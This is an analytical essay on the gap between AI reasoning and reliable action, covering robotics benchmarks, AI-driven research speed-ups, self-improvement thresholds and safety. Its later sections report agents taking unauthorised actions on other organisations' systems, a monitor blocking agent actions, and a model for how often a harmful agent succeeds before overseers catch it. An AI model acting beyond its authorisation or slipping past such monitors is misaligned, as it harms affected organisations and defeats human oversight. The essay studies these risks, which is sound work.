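Another test shows how quickly general models have improved at setting up and programming robots. In August 2025, Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts tried to get a four-legged robot to do a series of tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do them alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did every task the people had completed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. Professional roboticists would have been a harder comparison, and the researchers say language models are far from having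 solved robotics.

### Planning or movement?

A robot can fail because it has a bad plan or because it carries out a good plan badly. Reasoning could plausibly help much more with planning than with execution. Fable 5.2 designed three small electronic devices, including a USB speaker, but engineers assembled them, so the model needed no skill at movement. According to Libnanews, the devices worked without electrical changes, though they hadn't had full electrical or heat tests.

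Experiments by Bagherieh and colleagues suggest that the best models do more than plan. The researchers offered 13 models ready-made routines for grasping and placing objects. The six weakest models improved by up to 17.6 percentage points, but the four strongest did worse by up to 7.5 points. Reliable routines should have helped the strong models too if they were only good planners, but these routines sometimes failed and hid the details of what had gone wrong. The strong models did better when they chose each grip themselves and could see every mistake.

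Haiku 5.5 scored 19.8% on RoboDojo with notes from its own practice. Notes and code written by Opus 5.5 raised its score to 42.7%, still only half of Opus's own score. Presumably, the remaining gap is because Opus is better at seeing the scene accurately, adapting the instructions to it and correcting errors.

Choosing where a gripper should go is very different from controlling it while it moves. In Apple's harness, existing software calculates the joint angles and carries out the motion. Results also depend heavily on the interface. Another harness, Astranomy, had the model choose one small movement at a time and didn't let it run code. Opus 5.5 scored 25.3% on a set of 30 RoboLab tasks with Astranomy, compared with 84.7% on the same tasks with Apple's harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the full set of tasks with Astranomy, so general models can work in small steps. But much of Opus's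 success with Apple's harness seems to come from turning movement into geometry and programming, which it is already good at.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't separate these abilities. The most likely explanation of the Fable result is that better reasoning and vision improved both the model's plans and its choice of movements, while ordinary controllers carried out those movements. A better test would give the same models three ways to control a robot: a menu of ready-made skills, a list of gripper positions, and direct commands to the joints 25 times a second. The time limit would include the models' thinking time.

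Some tasks in this test would need a clever plan but only easy movements, such as finding a block hidden under one of several cups. Others would have an obvious plan but need precise or fast control, such as pushing a tube into a narrow hole or picking an object off a moving belt. If a new model improved only at finding the block, reasoning would have helped it plan. If it also got better at inserting the tube by commanding the robot's joints directly, its general abilities would have carried over to movement. The developer would have to confirm that the model wasn't trained on robot data, because outsiders can't tell.

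### Outside the laboratory

None of these tests put a general model to work in a home or a factory. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The written answers were nearly always good. When controlling the robot, the models often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the results don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a home. They do show that a model's sensible written answer is poor evidence of what it will do with a robot.

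Household robots also have a long history of missed forecasts. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

Driverless cars have got much further. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Arvind Narayanan writes in AI as Normal Technology that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, though he gives no crash figures. If he is right, AI became reliable at one demanding physical job before it could be trusted with much ordinary office work, the opposite of what Moravec's paradox predicts. But driving involves only a few controls, and a car is supposed to avoid touching things, so success at driving is little evidence of whether AI can fold laundry.

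Proving that a driverless car is reliable takes a long run of successes, as it does for office agents. If human drivers have one serious crash per million miles, a driverless car would have to drive about three million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. A major change to its software could make much of that evidence out of date.

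## What follows for AI research and safety if reasoning comes first?

How long agents and robots lag behind AI reasoning depends partly on how quickly researchers can improve them, and AI does a growing share of that research. If better reasoning makes AI research much faster, agents and robots may not lag for long.

AI research is a hard test for reasoning models because they are good at only some of the work. Suppose a researcher thinks a new training method will help agents notice their own mistakes. Writing the code is mostly checkable reasoning, but running the experiment can take weeks and many chips. Someone also has to decide whether the idea is worth testing and whether the result means what it seems to mean.

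An AI that gives expert advice but can't carry out a plan seems less dangerous than one that can do both, so a long gap between superhuman reasoning and reliable action might be good for safety.

### From superhuman coder to general ability

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known account of how checkable skills could lead to all the others. Its first milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as an AI company's best engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. These coders take over the engineering, so researchers can run more experiments. The faster research then produces an AI that is also better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments. Copies of that AI find better ways for machines to learn, until AI surpasses people at every intellectual task. In the scenario, the superhuman coder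 arrives in early 2027 and the last step comes by the end of that year.

On this route, the gap could close quickly even if Barnett is right that skill at mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to other jobs. Coding skill would only need to help invent a training method that makes models better at those jobs, such as running an airline's service desk.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett predicted that reasoning models would not automate AI research from end to end within the next few years, because much of the research depends on feedback from experiments. If 60% of a project's time goes to coding and analysis and 40% to waiting for experiments, making coding and analysis ten times faster makes the whole project only 2.2 times faster. Even if coding and analysis were instant, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

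Experiments also take most of the computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Small experiments can't fully replace large ones. The paper cites another estimate that improvements in pre-training methods have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. A researcher who tests every idea on a small model will therefore miss some of the benefit.

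A defender of *AI 2027* can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and choose tests that rule out more possibilities. This is a good reply, but it relies on AI having good judgement, which is harder to train than coding because it is harder to check.

The pattern of use in other sciences suggests that AI is taking on the quicker parts of research first. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports on Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Collecting data takes 28.6% of researchers' time but made up 11.5% of the sessions on Claude's main apps, and coming up with ideas takes 7.1% of their time but made up 4.2%. Data analysis made up a larger share of sessions than of researchers' time. But shares of sessions don't measure time saved, and one session that produces a good idea could save more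 time than many spent making charts.

### What AI already does inside the companies

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5, where AI would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it alone.

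Anthropic rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. The 26% is a share of the work, so it is weak evidence of how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude leads the easiest quarter, research may be hardly any faster. A person also supervises all of the work, so the figure is better evidence of Claude's ability than of its reliability without supervision.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is also a claim about peak capability, because the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. But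 over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

#### How much faster is the research?

METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic was progressing. From August to late October 2026, it had access to the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

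In August, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two accounts are fairly consistent, because if AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, research is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies go faster. METR also warns that its index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. A doubling on such tasks could leave agents' progress at ordinary office work unchanged.

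Some Anthropic employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. This could be true even if overall progress only doubled. Speeding up 55% of the work 12-fold doubles the overall pace, because the other 45% takes as long as before. But people are poor judges of their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, a response to an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

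According to the same review, research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. The gap between reasoning and action could therefore shrink even if *AI 2027* is wrong about superhuman researchers. If the pace of research doubled, and the speed-up extended to work on agents, four years of that work would take two.

### A research question without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do a whole research project. This was the six-day trial in which two agents stopped with much of their budget unspent. Each agent worked on a question that a paper's authors had spent months on, and those authors then graded the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and couldn't look up the answers.

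One agent had to design a detector for AI models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector was meant to warn when new data differed too much from the data the model had been given. The agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" and scored the agent's paper 1 out of 6. The other agent's paper, on the personalities that language models adopt, scored 2.

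The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of chip time and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Models have also become very good at reproducing other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that models could reproduce about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench test in 2024 and reached the top of the scale 15 months later.

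The trial gives some hope that AI reviewers could make open-ended research easier to check. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. If such a reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as rewards, as they use answer keys in mathematics. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

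The trial is strong evidence that these two agents failed, but weaker evidence about the limits of AI in general. It covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, which makes it less likely that poor agent software caused the failures. But the team couldn't test Anthropic's best model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research, and stronger models have come out since.

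An AI company may not need agents that can write original papers, either. Much of its progress could come from improving things it can measure, such as training speed, and agents have already beaten experts at some such tasks. There is also some evidence that agents' judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Choosing a good next step is valuable, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents mainly needed to recognise that the whole project had gone wrong.

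### Can the process feed itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. They work out how strong this feedback from machines designing better machines has to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

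Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds one:

r × e × c > 1.

- r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They estimate it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
- c is how much better algorithms raise the index. Their estimate is 6.5, which means that halving the computation needed for a given ability adds about 4.5 points.

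With these estimates, e has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At exactly that level, one extra point on the index speeds up research just enough to produce one more point.

One estimate of the productivity gain per point compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude's effect on productivity was close to zero in February 2025, each point multiplied productivity by the 16th root of 4, a gain of about 9%. Each extra point would then lead to only about 0.6 of another, so the effect would die away.

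This result depends on very rough numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A doubling, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give only 4% per point. Other plausible estimates make self-sustaining acceleration more likely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the rest unchanged, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so even 9% would be enough. They also expect e to rise as models improve, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

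#### Acceleration could widen the gap

A self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily make agents reliable. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. The acceleration needs only the narrow ones to sustain itself. Since these are probably easy to check, mathematics and programming could improve quickly while messier work improved slowly. In that case AI research would widen reasoning's lead over reliable action. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

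Acceleration can also reach a limit. Suppose training a model has two stages that need equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computation to zero, the total would fall only by half, and further progress would depend on the other stage.

*AI 2027* relies on narrow skill producing broad skill at some point. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A system trying to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use, something Dwarkesh Patel thinks current models lack. One such discovery could be enough, even if thousands of attempts failed, as long as a test could identify the one that worked. This part of the argument therefore depends on peak capability. Running large experiments without supervision, however, requires reliability, because a careless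 mistake can waste weeks of computation.

### Advisers that can't carry out plans

If the gap lasts, it might give people time to use AI's reasoning before they have to deal with capable agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately separating reasoning from agency. Its "Scientist AI" would have one part that proposes theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would express its uncertainty as probabilities and have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, including on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

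A lead in reasoning might provide some of the same benefits without a new design. Models that were excellent at proofs but poor at long tasks could verify critical software, look for holes in safety arguments and help design monitors for later agents, while people made every decision. With a longer lead, people could finish more of this work before agents became dangerous.

AI advice on safety would be most useful where people can check it. They can check a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of security flaw as they would any other formal proof. But they have no such check for whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use, and agents have shown poor judgement on open-ended questions like this. Companies also have to choose to use AI for safety work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work received about 6%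 of Anthropic's research computation in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computation for research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

A model that is bad at acting is also different from a system designed without goals. The models that write proofs are mostly the same ones that run agents, and better software can suddenly make them more capable. Two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Companies also have strong reasons to turn advisers into agents, as Gwern argued. Scientist AI is meant to stay harmless as it gets more intelligent, but a reasoning model that is safe only because it acts unreliably becomes less safe as it improves.

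A reasoning model used as a guardrail must be reliable, even though it only answers questions. A model that advises mathematicians can be wrong most of the time if a proof checker catches its errors, but a guardrail is itself the checker. If agents proposed 1,000 seriously harmful actions and the guardrail recognised 99% of them, ten would still get through.

### Answers can be enough

An AI that can't act can still do harm through the people who follow its advice. Someone with bad intentions could ask for a plan, carry it out and return with questions whenever something went wrong. The person would provide the physical skill, patience and common sense that the model lacked. The risk of this kind of misuse depends on how good the model's best answers are, so slow progress on agents offers little protection.

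Even simple software can turn a model's answers into actions. Keeping a model as an adviser therefore depends on controlling how people connect it to other systems, as well as on how the developer trains it.

### Harm takes less reliability than a job

An agent that fails too often for an employer to rely on can still do serious damage by succeeding once. In 2026, leading AI companies' own agents took unauthorised actions, including on other organisations' systems, and OpenAI paused some training as a result, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

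When many agents run at once, even rare events happen often. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. A monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in the month. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the count doesn't include any harmful actions the monitor missed.

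How much protection unreliability gives depends on whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt. If nobody notices its failures, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Now suppose that people notice each failure with probability d and stop the agent when they do. If its chance of success per attempt is p, the chance that it succeeds before they stop it is

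p / (p + (1 − p)d).

When p is 1% and d is 10%, the chance is only 9%. If the agent improves until p is 50%, the chance rises to 91% with the same monitoring. Clumsy agents are therefore much easier to control than competent ones, but only if someone is monitoring them and can stop them in time. Without monitoring, safety depends on agents being unable to do the harmful task even at their best.

Agents' poor results at work support the case for a safe period only if agents also fail at harmful tasks, even when given many attempts. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for employees, but a model could fail that test because its charts were cluttered and still be able to do damage.

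### How long a safe period would last

The hope for strong AI advisers conflicts with the hope for a long gap before AI can act reliably, because an AI that can speed up safety research can probably speed up work on better agents as well. If AI doubles the pace of work on agents, a two-year gap would shrink to one year. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place.

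In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily.

Slowing one project may not slow the research as a whole. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. But researchers moved computing to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction.
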